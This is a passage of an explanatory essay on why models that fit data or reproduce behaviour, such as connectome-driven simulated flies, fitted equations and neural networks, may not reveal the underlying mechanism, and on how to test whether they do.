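# Why a model that fits data or reproduces behaviour may not reveal the mechanism, and how to test whether it does

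## What it means to fit a model and what it means to find a mechanism

To explain how a fly walks, or how a person chooses between two gambles, scientists often build a model, which is a set of equations or a computer program whose output they can compare with what the fly or the person did. The *target system* is the real thing they are studying. Most models contain some numbers that nobody has measured and no theory supplies. The modeller adjusts these *free parameters* until the output comes as close as possible to the recordings, or until the model can perform the task. The model's *fit* is how closely its output then matches the data.

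The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* collects several definitions of *mechanism*, each meant to capture how scientists use the word. In the version by the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen, a mechanism is a structure that does something because of its parts, what the parts do and how they are organised. For judging a model, the mechanism is therefore how the target system's parts act and interact to produce its behaviour. Fit is a relation between two sets of numbers, whereas the fly's mechanism would exist even if nobody had ever modelled it.

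The remaining term is *flexibility*, the range of outcomes a model could have matched by changing its free parameters. If a model could have matched any sequence of turns, we learn little about an animal when the model matches the turns that animal made.

### How training sets a network's parameters

The problem is especially serious for neural networks, because they can have millions of free parameters. A network is a calculation made of many small, similar steps called units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to other units. The weights are free parameters, and they usually start at random values.

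Training changes the network's weights. A computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would shrink or enlarge that error. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with more examples. If $w$ is a weight, $L$ the error and $\eta$ a small step size, each round replaces $w$ with $w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$. In deep reinforcement learning, the computer scores the results of the network's actions with a numerical reward, rather than comparing them with right answers, and adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

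In the plain form of this procedure, the error or reward depends only on the model's output, so any weights that produce the right output will do, whether or not the model works the way the target system does.

### Four claims a successful model may support

When a model succeeds, its authors may go on to claim any of four things. "The model explains the behaviour" can mean each of them, which is a good reason to distrust the phrase. From weakest to strongest:

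1. The model summarises the data. A close fit is enough, provided that the model is simpler than the data it stands in for.
2. The model predicts new data. This takes *held-out data*, which the modeller kept back from the fitting, or measurements made afterwards.
3. The model shows one way the behaviour could arise. This takes a working demonstration that the parts in the model are sufficient, with no unacknowledged help from elsewhere.
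4. The model shows how the target system does it. This takes evidence about the target system's own parts, and evidence against the rival mechanisms that would have produced the same behaviour.

The order is from least to most ambitious, but a model can meet a more ambitious standard without meeting every one before it. For example, a toy robot can show that a simple rule is enough to produce some behaviour without predicting what any particular animal will do next.

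One of the most successful models in biology shows how much fitting data differs from finding a mechanism. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) wrote equations for the electrical impulse in the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre thick enough to hold an electrode. They obtained the constants from "voltage clamp" records, in which a circuit holds the voltage across the fibre's membrane at a chosen value while the experimenter measures the current. The equations fitted those records well. With the constants unchanged, they also predicted, with fair accuracy, the impulse's shape, height and speed along the fibre, and the refractory period that follows it. Hodgkin and Huxley regarded it as established that fairly simple changes in the membrane's permeability to ions were "a sufficient explanation" of these phenomena.

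They went no further on the strength of the fit. Equations of a very different form, they thought, could have described the voltage clamp data equally well and would probably have predicted the rest equally well too. So the success of theirs was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had tentatively pictured for the permeability changes. This is a striking thing to find in a paper whose predictions had come out so well, and whose equations had little room for manoeuvre. (Adjusting them to suit the new phenomena would have been extremely difficult, the authors remark, since one could rarely tell in advance what a given change would do.)

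They did claim to know part of how the axon works. Their paper concludes that the axon's responses are due to reversible changes in sodium and potassium permeability. They left open how a membrane changes its permeability. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, a history of the field, points out that none of their papers mentions ion channels, the pores in the membrane that later work showed to be responsible. A claim about mechanism therefore has to specify its level of detail, because evidence that settles the question at one level can leave it open at the next level down.

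### Two agents that alternate

Predicting a behaviour is different from knowing its mechanism. For example, an animal might meet a series of junctions and turn left, right, left, right. Agent A remembers its last turn and reverses it. Agent B remembers no turns but goes by trial number, left on odd trials and right on even ones. Both fit the record perfectly and will also predict the next hundred turns perfectly, so no amount of held-out data of the same sort can separate them.

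On trial 5, where left is due, the experimenter blocks the left arm and forces a right turn.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (forced) | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | left | right | left | right | right | left | right |
| Agent B | left | right | left | right | right | right | left |

On trial 6, A goes left because it last went right, and B goes right because 6 is even. They disagree on every free trial from then on, because the forced turn made "the opposite of last time" differ from "the next item on the list". In ordinary trials the two are always the same.

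Biologists have run a very similar experiment. Many invertebrates alternate their turns, and Kawai (2011), in *Issues and implications of turn alternation in invertebrates*, defines turn alternation by the response to a forced turn. Hughes (1989), in *Tactile Cues, Bilaterally Asymmetrical Leg Movements and Body Distortion*, sent 48 woodlice one at a time through a runway with a single right-angled bend, which forced half of them left and half right. After leaving the runway, 43 of the 48 turned the opposite way. If woodlice worked like Agent B, the direction of the bend would have made no difference, and only about half would have turned the opposite way.

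So the woodlouse resembles A. But A is only a rule, which an animal could carry out in several ways. The trace of the last turn might lie in the unequal work of the legs on the two sides or in the bending of the body segments, and touch against the walls could also contribute. In a further experiment to separate legs from body, Hughes lined the outer half of the floor around the bend with smooth glass for half the animals. The glass should change how hard the legs on each side work, and so reduce the later turn, while the body bends as before. He concluded that the legs supply the signal. The forced turn had ruled out the fixed list, but finding which part of the animal carries out the rule took a different experiment, one that tested the legs against the bending of the body.

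### The elephant

Physicists often warn about free parameters by repeating a remark that Enrico Fermi made to the physicist Freeman Dyson in 1953. Dyson (2004) recalls travelling to Chicago that spring to show Fermi graphs of his Cornell group's calculations of how particles called mesons scatter off protons. The results agreed pretty well with Fermi's measurements. Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters the calculations used. Dyson thought of the cut-off procedures that the group had needed to get any answer at all, and said four. Fermi replied that his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, used to say "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", and that a fifth would let him wiggle its trunk.

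We therefore know the saying only from Dyson's memory of what Fermi remembered, and Dyson's spoken account on Web of Stories gives the exchange in slightly different words. The theory, however, was certainly wrong. Mesons and protons are made of quarks, which nobody had yet thought of, and no choice of values for the theory's four parameters could have added quarks to it. Dyson stresses that no discrepancy between theory and experiment had revealed the error. Fermi distrusted the work because it was based on neither a clear physical picture nor self-consistent mathematics.

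The elephant itself had to wait. Mayer, Khairy and Howard (2010), in *Drawing an elephant with four complex parameters*, treated the animal's outline as the path of a moving point and wrote each coordinate as a Fourier series, a sum of sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency:

$$x(t) = \sum_k \left(A_k \cos kt + B_k \sin kt\right)$$

with a similar sum for $y(t)$. They discarded the small terms and packed the rest into four complex numbers. An attempt in 1975 had needed about 30 terms.

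However, a complex number consists of two real numbers, so Jin and Yuan (2024), in *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters*, count eight parameters in that drawing, or twenty including the coefficients set to zero. Their own elephant, seen from the front, uses four non-zero cosine terms. It also uses an average radius taken from the sketch they were fitting, and it needs no sine terms because an elephant's face is symmetric.

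The number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's flexibility. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cites the family of curves $y = \sin \alpha x$, which has one free parameter. Yet any number of points can be placed so that, whichever of them we want above the curve and whichever below, some value of $\alpha$ will achieve it. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) fits whole data sets with a single number that encodes the data in its digits, which may run to tens of thousands. Fermi's question to Dyson about the number of parameters was a good one, but the answer is sometimes a bad guide to what else a model could have fitted.

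### Epicycles

In the astronomy of Ptolemy, who worked in the second century, a planet rides on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre rides on a larger circle, the deferent. Nothing in the geometry prevents an astronomer from mounting another circle on the epicycle, and another on that. If complex numbers stand for points in the plane, a stack of $n$ circles puts the planet at

$$z(t) = a_1 e^{ik_1 t} + a_2 e^{ik_2 t} + \dots + a_n e^{ik_n t}$$

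where each $a$ gives a circle's radius and starting point and each $k$ its speed and direction. In 1960 the philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy*, set out what such stacks can do. Take any repeating orbit that forms an unbroken curve of finite length, and any margin of error above zero. Some finite number of circles will keep the calculated planet within that margin of the real one at all times. The orbit may even be a square. The mathematics is the Fourier series again, and Mayer and colleagues themselves compare the finer corrections to their elephant with Ptolemy's epicycles.

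An astronomer free to add circles can therefore match almost any orbit, but the match reveals nothing about what moves the planets. The popular story that astronomers kept adding circles until the system became a laughing stock is pure myth, according to *From Kepler to Ptolemy 1* (2024), an essay on the history of astronomy.

*Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* (Gallavotti, 2008) works through the ancient theories of the Moon. Hipparchus used one deferent and one epicycle, which worked for eclipses but was somewhat wrong at half moon. Ptolemy corrected this by letting the deferent's centre move, and Copernicus later did so with a second epicycle. The two corrected theories give the Moon's longitude about equally well. But Ptolemy's also makes the Moon's distance from the Earth vary so much that its apparent size ought to change conspicuously, and it does not, which worried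 Copernicus greatly. The evidence against Ptolemy's theory came from apparent size, which the theory had not been built to match.

A neural network, like the circles, can predict the motion of planets without recovering the law behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions on held-out data had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, none of which made physical sense, and three omitted the distance between planet and sun.

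This failure is not inherent to neural networks. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed how the network received positions and how far back it could look. When it could see a long stretch of past positions, the network predicted by fitting an ellipse and continuing the curve. When it could see only the immediate past, it developed an internal representation of forces. The same kind of network had learned two different ways to do the same prediction task, and the researchers had to look inside it to tell which one it was using.

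### Questions for a judge

Someone judging a fitted model can ask the following questions, roughly in this order. The early ones can be answered from the paper and perhaps its code, but the later ones may require experiments on the animal.

1. Which of the four claims are the authors making, about which target system, and which of the model's numbers were free? A model in which a worm's wiring makes a simulated fly walk is a good one to practise on.
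2. Could a different mechanism produce the same behaviour? For some kinds of model there are formal proofs that one can.
3. What else could the model have fitted?
4. Does the model still succeed when someone removes, shuffles or replaces the part that is supposed to matter?
5. Does the fitting method find the right answer in an artificial system whose workings are known?
6. Does the model predict data and conditions that played no part in the fitting, above all where its rivals predict something different?
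7. What happens when an experimenter changes the corresponding part of the real system?
8. If the mechanism is still unknown after all that, what can the model be used for?

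## A worm's wiring that makes a simulated fly walk

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fruit fly. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to groom itself when dust settles on it, then walks on and begins to eat. Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. An upload is supposed to be a copy, so the simulation would have to work the way the fly works, as well as walk like one.

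Two weeks later, a group at the University of Washington posted a model in which a simulated fly walks with a worm's nervous system.

### What Eon connected to what

Eon Systems built its fly mostly by joining published models of the brain to a published model of the body. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the project "an integration effort".

The main brain model starts from the fly's *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses (points of contact). Philip Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, and his colleagues had turned this map into a simulation of about 140,000 neurons with roughly 50 million synaptic connections. Each simulated neuron adds up the pulses it receives while the total slowly leaks away. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out its own pulse and the total resets.

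The model had few free parameters for its size. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron had the same settings. The strength of each connection was its synapse count, positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones, multiplied by a single constant that Shiu's team found by trial and error.

The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It moves inside a physics engine, a program that works out forces and collisions. Eon ran brain and body in a loop:

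1. Events in the virtual world switch on particular sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or mouthparts activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons of the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few *descending neurons*, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain towards the body, and turns it into simple commands. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, steer. Another, oDN1, sets the forward speed, and others start grooming. For feeding, the software reads a motor neuron of the mouthparts.
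4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds under those commands, which changes what it senses, and the loop begins again.

Eon Systems used only a small selection of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons to control the simulated body. It compares the arrangement to a car, whose path an observer can largely predict from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The fly's equivalent of the engine is a set of body controllers, which had already been trained by imitation to walk like a fly. Eon took these controllers from other researchers' software and modified them slightly. The brain model could increase speed or trigger a turn, but it did not compute where to place the six legs.

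Vision came from a second published model, which predicts the activity of the fly's visual neurons. Eon fed these predictions into the brain model but called them somewhat "decorative", because they did not substantially influence what the fly did.

Eon also acknowledged that the simulated neurons lack most of the biology of real ones, that the model leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and that it covers only a few senses and behaviours. Nobody knows exactly how strongly a given descending neuron should turn the body, so Eon set these mappings by hand, "somewhat arbitrarily". It also wrote that nobody should yet take the results as proof that the wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. The word "upload" hardly fits a model with these limits. Shiu told The Transmitter that the system was not a "full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin"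 or "embodied model" might be better names.

The two accounts differ on how Eon connected the parts. According to The Transmitter, Eon used deep reinforcement learning to connect them and trained the networks to emulate a walking fly. Eon Systems mentions reinforcement learning as one way to obtain the mappings between brain and body, but says it set its own by hand. The only training it describes in its walking fly is that of the body controllers, which may be what the journalist had in mind. Eon's account is probably the better guide, because it is more specific and admits to something rather unimpressive, but outsiders could not check it. A programmer who spent three days rebuilding part of the system, and wrote it up in *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, complained that Eon had released no code.

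Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. His objection applies whichever account is right. If the controllers can already produce walking, a random network only has to start them, and if training joined the parts, it may have made up for whatever the network lacked.

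### How a network learns to walk by imitation

*Motion imitation* is reinforcement learning in which the reward measures how closely a simulated body follows an animal's recorded movements. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that the Washington group later used for its worm-driven fly.

For the fly, the process started with video of real flies walking on a ball, recorded at 300 frames a second. Software located points on each fly's body in three dimensions, then found the joint angles that would put the simulated body in the same posture. This gave a target pose for every moment of the recording.

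Training then places the simulated body in one of the recorded poses. At each step a neural network takes in information about the body and puts out a torque, or turning force, for each joint. The physics engine calculates how the body moves, and the program scores the new pose against the recording. It gives a separate score to each of several features, such as the joint angles, the body's position and the placing of the claws:

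$$r_i = \exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance between the simulated feature and the recorded one, and $\sigma_i$ is a tolerance that the researchers choose. A perfect match scores 1. A miss by one tolerance scores about 0.61, and a miss by three scores about 0.01. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores, minus penalties for using a lot of force or energy and for changing the commands abruptly. If the body strays too far from the recording, the program stops the attempt and starts another.

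Nobody recorded the torques, so the program has to find suitable ones by trial and error, using an algorithm called *proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO. The "policy" is the network that chooses the actions. It assigns probabilities to a range of torques, so its actions vary slightly between attempts. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. If the policy pushes a little harder with one leg and the reward that follows is higher than the critic's estimate, PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make that push more likely in that situation. If the reward is lower, PPO makes the push less likely.

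"Proximal" means that the policy stays near its previous version. If $A$ is the amount by which the reward beat the estimate, and $\rho$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, the usual form of PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action earns nothing further in that round once it has become 20 per cent more likely. Without this brake, a few lucky attempts could wreck a policy that mostly worked.

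Training runs thousands of simulated bodies at once. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the fly came within 5 per cent of its best reward after about 120 million steps, or about 67 hours of simulated walking at 500 steps a second.

The reward contains no term for neural activity. It does not determine the torques either, since many combinations of muscle activity can move a leg along the same path. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. They write that their trained controllers do not necessarily reflect the animal's actual motor commands, and that narrowing the possibilities would require recordings of muscle activity or ground forces.

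One of their experiments bears directly on Eon's video, although it used a simulated rat. They froze the weights of the part of the trained network that produces the torques, then trained a new network to control it. They rewarded the new network only for moving the rat forward at a set speed, yet the rat's footfalls were strikingly similar to those of real rodents. A network that learned the same task from scratch, without the frozen part, also reached the set speed, but its movement was jittery and unnatural. The natural gait came from the frozen controller and the recordings used to train it.

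Eon's brain model of 140,000 neurons steers its body controllers in much the same way. The fly's natural walk in the video is therefore good evidence about the controllers but hardly any about the neurons.

### The digital sphinx

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, made the point by building something absurd. They took the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long that moves by wiggling, and attached it to the body of a fly. They had been at work since December, The Transmitter reports, and hurried the preprint out in response to Eon's announcement. (Eon had approached Bingni Brunton and John Tuthill, the paper's last author, about a collaboration the year before, but nothing came of it.)

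The worm has 302 neurons, which the model divides into 82 sensory neurons, 140 motor neurons and 80 interneurons that lie between them. Most of the worm's neurons do not fire pulses, so each simulated neuron has a smoothly varying level of activity. The synapse counts in the worm's connectome set the strengths of the connections, and the chemical each neuron releases determines whether they are positive or negative. The network is *recurrent*, meaning that its units feed back on one another, so its activity depends on its past activity.

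The simulated fly's body has 67 rigid parts and comes from an earlier project, *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*.

1. In the fly's body, 148 sensors report the angles of the legs and body and how fast these are changing.
2. A fixed table of random numbers mixes the 148 readings into inputs for the worm's 82 sensory neurons. The researchers did not distinguish between types of sensory neuron, so the angle of a fly's knee may arrive at a neuron with which the worm smells.
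3. Activity spreads through the worm's network to its 140 motor neurons.
4. A trained network, the *motor decoder*, squeezes the motor neurons' activity through a bottleneck of 16 numbers and expands these into torques.
5. The torques drive 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The legs move, and the sensors report again.

In outline,

$$u_t = R\tanh(s_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = F(Wx_t,\,u_t), \qquad a_t = D_\theta(m_t)$$

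where $s_t$ stands for the sensor readings, adjusted to a common scale, and the function tanh keeps extreme readings within bounds. The inputs to the worm are $u_t$, the activity of all its neurons is $x_t$, the motor neurons' share of that activity is $m_t$, and the torques are $a_t$. The random table $R$ never changed. Neither did $W$, the strengths of the worm's connections, nor the rule $F$ by which its neurons respond. PPO adjusted only $\theta$, the weights of the decoder, to bring the leg joints closer to those of real walking flies.

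All the learning that shaped the walk therefore took place in the decoder, a network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs that corresponds to nothing in either animal. The training algorithm treated the worm's nervous system as part of the environment, like the floor. The paper does not give the decoder's size, but such networks are not small. In Zhang and colleagues' controller for a simulated mouse arm, the decoder has three layers of 512 units, with more than half a million weights between those layers alone.

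The sphinx walked, and Brunton and colleagues describe its walking as highly realistic in both the path of each joint and the coordination of the legs. They show a video and plot sample joint angles over those of real flies, but they give no overall figure for the error. They also call the model "scientifically meaningless". A fly has more leg motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total, and nothing in the worm evolved to move a leg.

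The only claim made for the sphinx is that the whole assembly can walk, and its only free parameters were in the decoder. The wiring, which makes the model look biological, was not fitted to walking, but it comes from a worm and is wrong for a fly. Leaving the wiring unfitted is therefore no evidence that it is right. This one example is enough to show that a model can walk like a fly without its nervous system working like a fly's.

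The sphinx is not a replica of Eon's fly, however.

| | Eon's fly, by Eon's account | The digital sphinx |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous system | About 140,000 neurons, from a fly | 302 neurons, from a worm |
| Input from the body | To sensory neurons suited to the stimulus | Random mixture of 148 sensor readings |
| Route to the legs | Hand-set commands to ready-made controllers | Trained decoder |
| What training adjusted | The controllers, separately from the brain | The decoder, with the worm's network in the loop |

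Eon's choices are much better in some respects. It used the right animal, and experiments had already linked the sensory neurons and control handles it chose to the behaviour in question. The brain model also had some support before it was given a body, because Eon Systems says it had recovered much of the path from sensation to action in feeding and grooming. The sphinx does not undermine that support, but it does mean that Eon could not use a realistic walk to add to it.

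Brunton and colleagues write that an unrealistic interface makes the whole model meaningless even when the brain and body are each accurate. This second lesson goes beyond their experiment. The sphinx had the wrong animal's brain as well as a nonsensical interface, so it cannot show what a bad interface would do to a model with the right brain. The lesson may well be true of Eon's model, which is in that situation, but it needs a separate argument.

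### What the reviewers objected to

The journal eLife published *The digital sphinx* with three anonymous reviews on 17 August 2026. The editors called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but asked for more extensive analyses and a better description of the methods. The published version is the original preprint, which the authors had not revised by mid-September.

The reviewers found the most obvious gap in the paper's explanation of its own result. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network could have worked "equally well" in place of the worm's, because all the learning happens in the decoder. They compare their model to *reservoir computing*, a technique in which a fixed recurrent network turns its inputs into a rich mixture of signals and training adjusts only the part that reads them. One reviewer replied that they should test a random network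 rather than assume the result. The paper does not test the claim, and the claim does not follow from where the learning happens. In some random networks, activity would die out before it reached the motor neurons, leaving the decoder with no signal to use.

However, this kind of fly walking probably does not need the worm's wiring. Zhang and colleagues, who include Brunton and her co-author Elliott Abe, had already trained the same fly body to walk without a connectome, as had the team that built the body. But the comparison is not like for like, because the standard controller in Zhang and colleagues' software also receives the target poses for the next five steps. The sphinx paper does not say whether its trained network received these too. If it did, the worm's wiring had even less to contribute, since the decoder would have received information about where the legs had to go next. Showing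 that the worm's wiring is no better than any other would require replacing it with shuffled or random wiring and keeping everything else the same.

Two reviewers doubted that the model was as meaningless as its authors said. Worms wiggle rhythmically, and biologists think that flies walk with the help of *central pattern generators*, circuits that produce a rhythm without rhythmic input. The worm's network might have supplied a real biological rhythm, which the decoder spread across six legs. In that case, the decoder would have been doing roughly the job of the circuits between a fly's rhythm generator and its muscles, and we might learn something from how it did so.

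This objection is fair, and the paper does not settle it. The simulated worm neurons did rise and fall in regular cycles. The authors attribute this to the legs, arguing that sensory signals from each step drove the worm's neurons. But in a closed loop the neurons also drive the legs, so recordings of the two together cannot show which generates the rhythm. It would be much more informative to cut the sensory input and see whether the worm's network keeps cycling. If it did, the sphinx would contain a working rhythm generator. That would still reveal little about flies, because, as one of these reviewers also pointed out, many different arrangements of neurons can produce a rhythm. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratories, looked for the source of the rhythm in the fly's own wiring.

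One reviewer also complained that imitating a stretch of behaviour is a task of "unspecified, and possibly low complexity", so success at it may not be interesting even in a model built entirely from biological data. Zhang and colleagues' training times offer some support for this. Their fly, which only had to walk, needed about 120 million training steps, while their rat, which had to walk, rear and groom, needed about 650 million. The fly's scores for position, direction and joint angles all rose quickly and almost together, whereas the rat had to get its body into roughly the right place before it could refine its posture.

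Training time is a crude measure, though. Their simulated worm needed about 520 million steps just to wriggle forwards and backwards, perhaps because it has 95 muscles to coordinate. Steady walking is easy to imitate mainly because it repeats. A controller that gets one cycle right and returns to its starting pose has learned most of what it needs. A reviewer suspected that the worm's wiring would have been worse at imitating visual navigation or the ring of neurons that a fly uses as a compass. The sphinx therefore shows that realistic walking is weak evidence about a nervous system, but it does not settle how far the same is true of behaviour that depends on memory or vision.

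The same reviewer who doubted the task wanted the paper's warning to cover any procedure that fits a model with many parameters, not just deep reinforcement learning. This is surely right, since the network that predicted the planets without recovering Newton's law was trained without rewards. The reviewer added that the criticisms of Eon also largely apply to published research that uses reinforcement learning to fill in unknown parameters, and that the paper had been too lenient on this research.

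Researchers who train models this way can argue that training can stand in for the learning and tuning that happen as an animal develops, and the reviewer thought the paper should have acknowledged this. The argument is reasonable where training adjusts something the animal also has, such as the strength of its synapses. It does not apply to the sphinx, because training adjusted a decoder that no animal has. Even where the parts do correspond, training may settle on values that the animal never uses, so researchers still have to compare the trained values with the animal's.

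The problem came up again in September 2026, when the release of a new connectome, which includes the fly's nerve cord as well as its brain, set off a wave of amateur demonstrations in which fly brains appeared to play video games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault looked into those whose code he could find. The maker of the Beat Saber fly had said that it was overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault wrote that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, which trained either a very flexible network on top of the connectome or the connectome's own connections.

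A reviewer who admired the sphinx worried that it would lead readers to dismiss all such models. Brunton and colleagues think a virtual animal could still be a powerful complement to experiments if its inputs and outputs connect to the right sensors and muscles and it makes predictions that biologists can test. The reviewer also raised a question that the paper does not answer. Brunton and colleagues knew that their model could not explain how a fly walks because they had given it a worm's wiring. If they had used the wiring of a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly, could anyone have told from the trained model itself whether it explained the fly's walking?

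Another reviewer wondered whether a meaningful solution might be sparse, relying on only a few neurons, whereas the sphinx uses many. That is worth trying, but modellers can usually get a sparse solution by adding a penalty for activity to the reward, and a worm's network could be trained to earn that reward too.

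## Why different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour

The digital sphinx is a single example, and its makers designed it to be absurd. But for several kinds of model, general proofs show how to start with one mechanism that produces a behaviour and construct others that produce exactly the same behaviour.

Philosophers speak of *underdetermination* when the data are compatible with several different mechanisms. Sometimes more data would solve the problem. Ten tosses are rarely enough to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but ten thousand are. In other cases, as with the two agents that alternated their turns, more data of the same kind would not help. Suppose two suitcases on a scale weigh 30 kilograms together. Weighing the pair a thousand times could give the total to the gram, but it would not show how much each suitcase weighs. Taking one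 off the scale and weighing the other alone would show this.

A set of parameters or a mechanism is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data could single it out. For example, you can't identify the weight of each of two suitcases by weighing them together, however many times you do it, but you can by weighing them separately.

### Two systems with the same output

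A system with two hidden units is enough to show how this happens in a network. An observer can send in a signal and read the output but cannot see the units. At each step, every unit's activity is a weighted sum of the units' previous activities, plus any input:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t$$

Here $x$ lists the activities of the two units, $u$ is the input and $y$ the output. The two systems are:

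$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad B_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad C_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&-0.45\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B_2=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad C_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1.4\end{pmatrix}$$

In System 1 the units do not interact. At each step, one keeps 90 per cent of its activity and the other keeps 50 per cent, and the output is the sum of their activities. In System 2 the units are coupled. The first unit's new activity is 1.4 times its own previous activity minus 0.45 times the second's, and the second unit's new activity is the first's previous activity. Both systems start at rest and receive a single pulse of size 1.

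| Step after the pulse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1, first unit | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| System 1, second unit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| **System 1, output** | 2 | 1.4 | 1.06 | 0.854 |
| System 2, first unit | 1 | 1.4 | 1.51 | 1.484 |
| System 2, second unit | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.51 |
| **System 2, output** | 2 | 1.4 | 1.06 | 0.854 |

The two systems' outputs always agree because they start with the same two numbers and follow the same rule. Each output from the third onwards is 1.4 times the previous one minus 0.45 times the one before that, so the third is 1.4 × 1.4 − 0.45 × 2 = 1.06. Both systems are linear, so their response to any input is the sum of their responses to separate pulses. Those responses are identical, so no other input would distinguish the systems either.

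A biologist would still describe the two systems very differently. System 1 has a slow process and a fast one running side by side. System 2 has a unit that excites itself and a second unit that restrains it after a delay. Holding the second unit at zero shows which system is in the box. System 1 then gives 1, 0.9, 0.81 and decays towards zero, while System 2 gives 2, 2.8, 3.92 and keeps growing because nothing restrains the first unit.

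The two systems come from a general rule. Take any invertible matrix $T$, which is a way of mixing the hidden activities that can be undone, and define new hidden activities $z = Tx$. If

$$A' = TAT^{-1}, \qquad B' = TB, \qquad C' = CT^{-1}$$

then the output is $C'z = CT^{-1}Tx = Cx$, exactly as before. In the example,

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}2.25&-1.25\\2.5&-2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

so the second unit of System 2 is two and a half times the difference between the units of System 1. With two hidden units, $T$ has four numbers to choose. With a hundred it has ten thousand, and nearly every choice gives different wiring with the same behaviour.

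Every matrix $TAT^{-1}$ has the same eigenvalues as $A$, here 0.9 and 0.5, so an observer can still learn from the output how fast the system's activity dies away, but not which units are connected to which.

Choosing System 1 because its wiring is simpler can lead to the wrong mechanism. Whenever the eigenvalues are real and all different, some choice of $T$ turns the system into separate units that do not affect each other. A modeller who always chose the simplest wiring would therefore report unconnected units in all such systems, including those whose units are coupled.

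Because real neurons are not linear, a mixture of several neurons with thresholds will not usually behave like a single neuron with a threshold. A modeller who knows what a single neuron can do may therefore rule out most of the alternative models whose units are such mixtures, though this depends on how accurate that knowledge is.

### Moore's machines

Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, studied the same problem in 1956 for machines that move between a finite number of internal states. An experimenter may press such a machine's buttons and read its outputs but may not open it. Moore proved that for any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same outputs, even though a further experiment could distinguish the two. This ambiguity comes from having too little data. If the experimenter knows an upper limit on the number of states, and the machine can always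 get back to any state it has left, a long enough experiment narrows the possibilities to machines that behave identically.

Experiments that observe a machine only from outside cannot distinguish it from another machine that always behaves the same way. A machine that flips between two states, putting out "left" in one and "right" in the other, behaves exactly like a machine that cycles through four states, putting out left, right, left, right. Every machine has a smallest equivalent, and its behaviour can identify only that one. An animal's actual mechanism may be larger than the smallest one that would produce the same behaviour.

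### Inferring goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one that earns the most reward in the long run. Different rewards can have the same best policy, so we may not be able to work backwards from an animal's or a person's choices to the rewards behind them.

One family of examples comes from a practical trick called reward shaping. Programmers often add small extra rewards to guide a learner towards its goal, and badly chosen ones can teach it to collect the extras instead. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, looked for extras that do no harm. They attached a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$, and added

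$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $r_t$ is the original reward at step $t$, the total becomes

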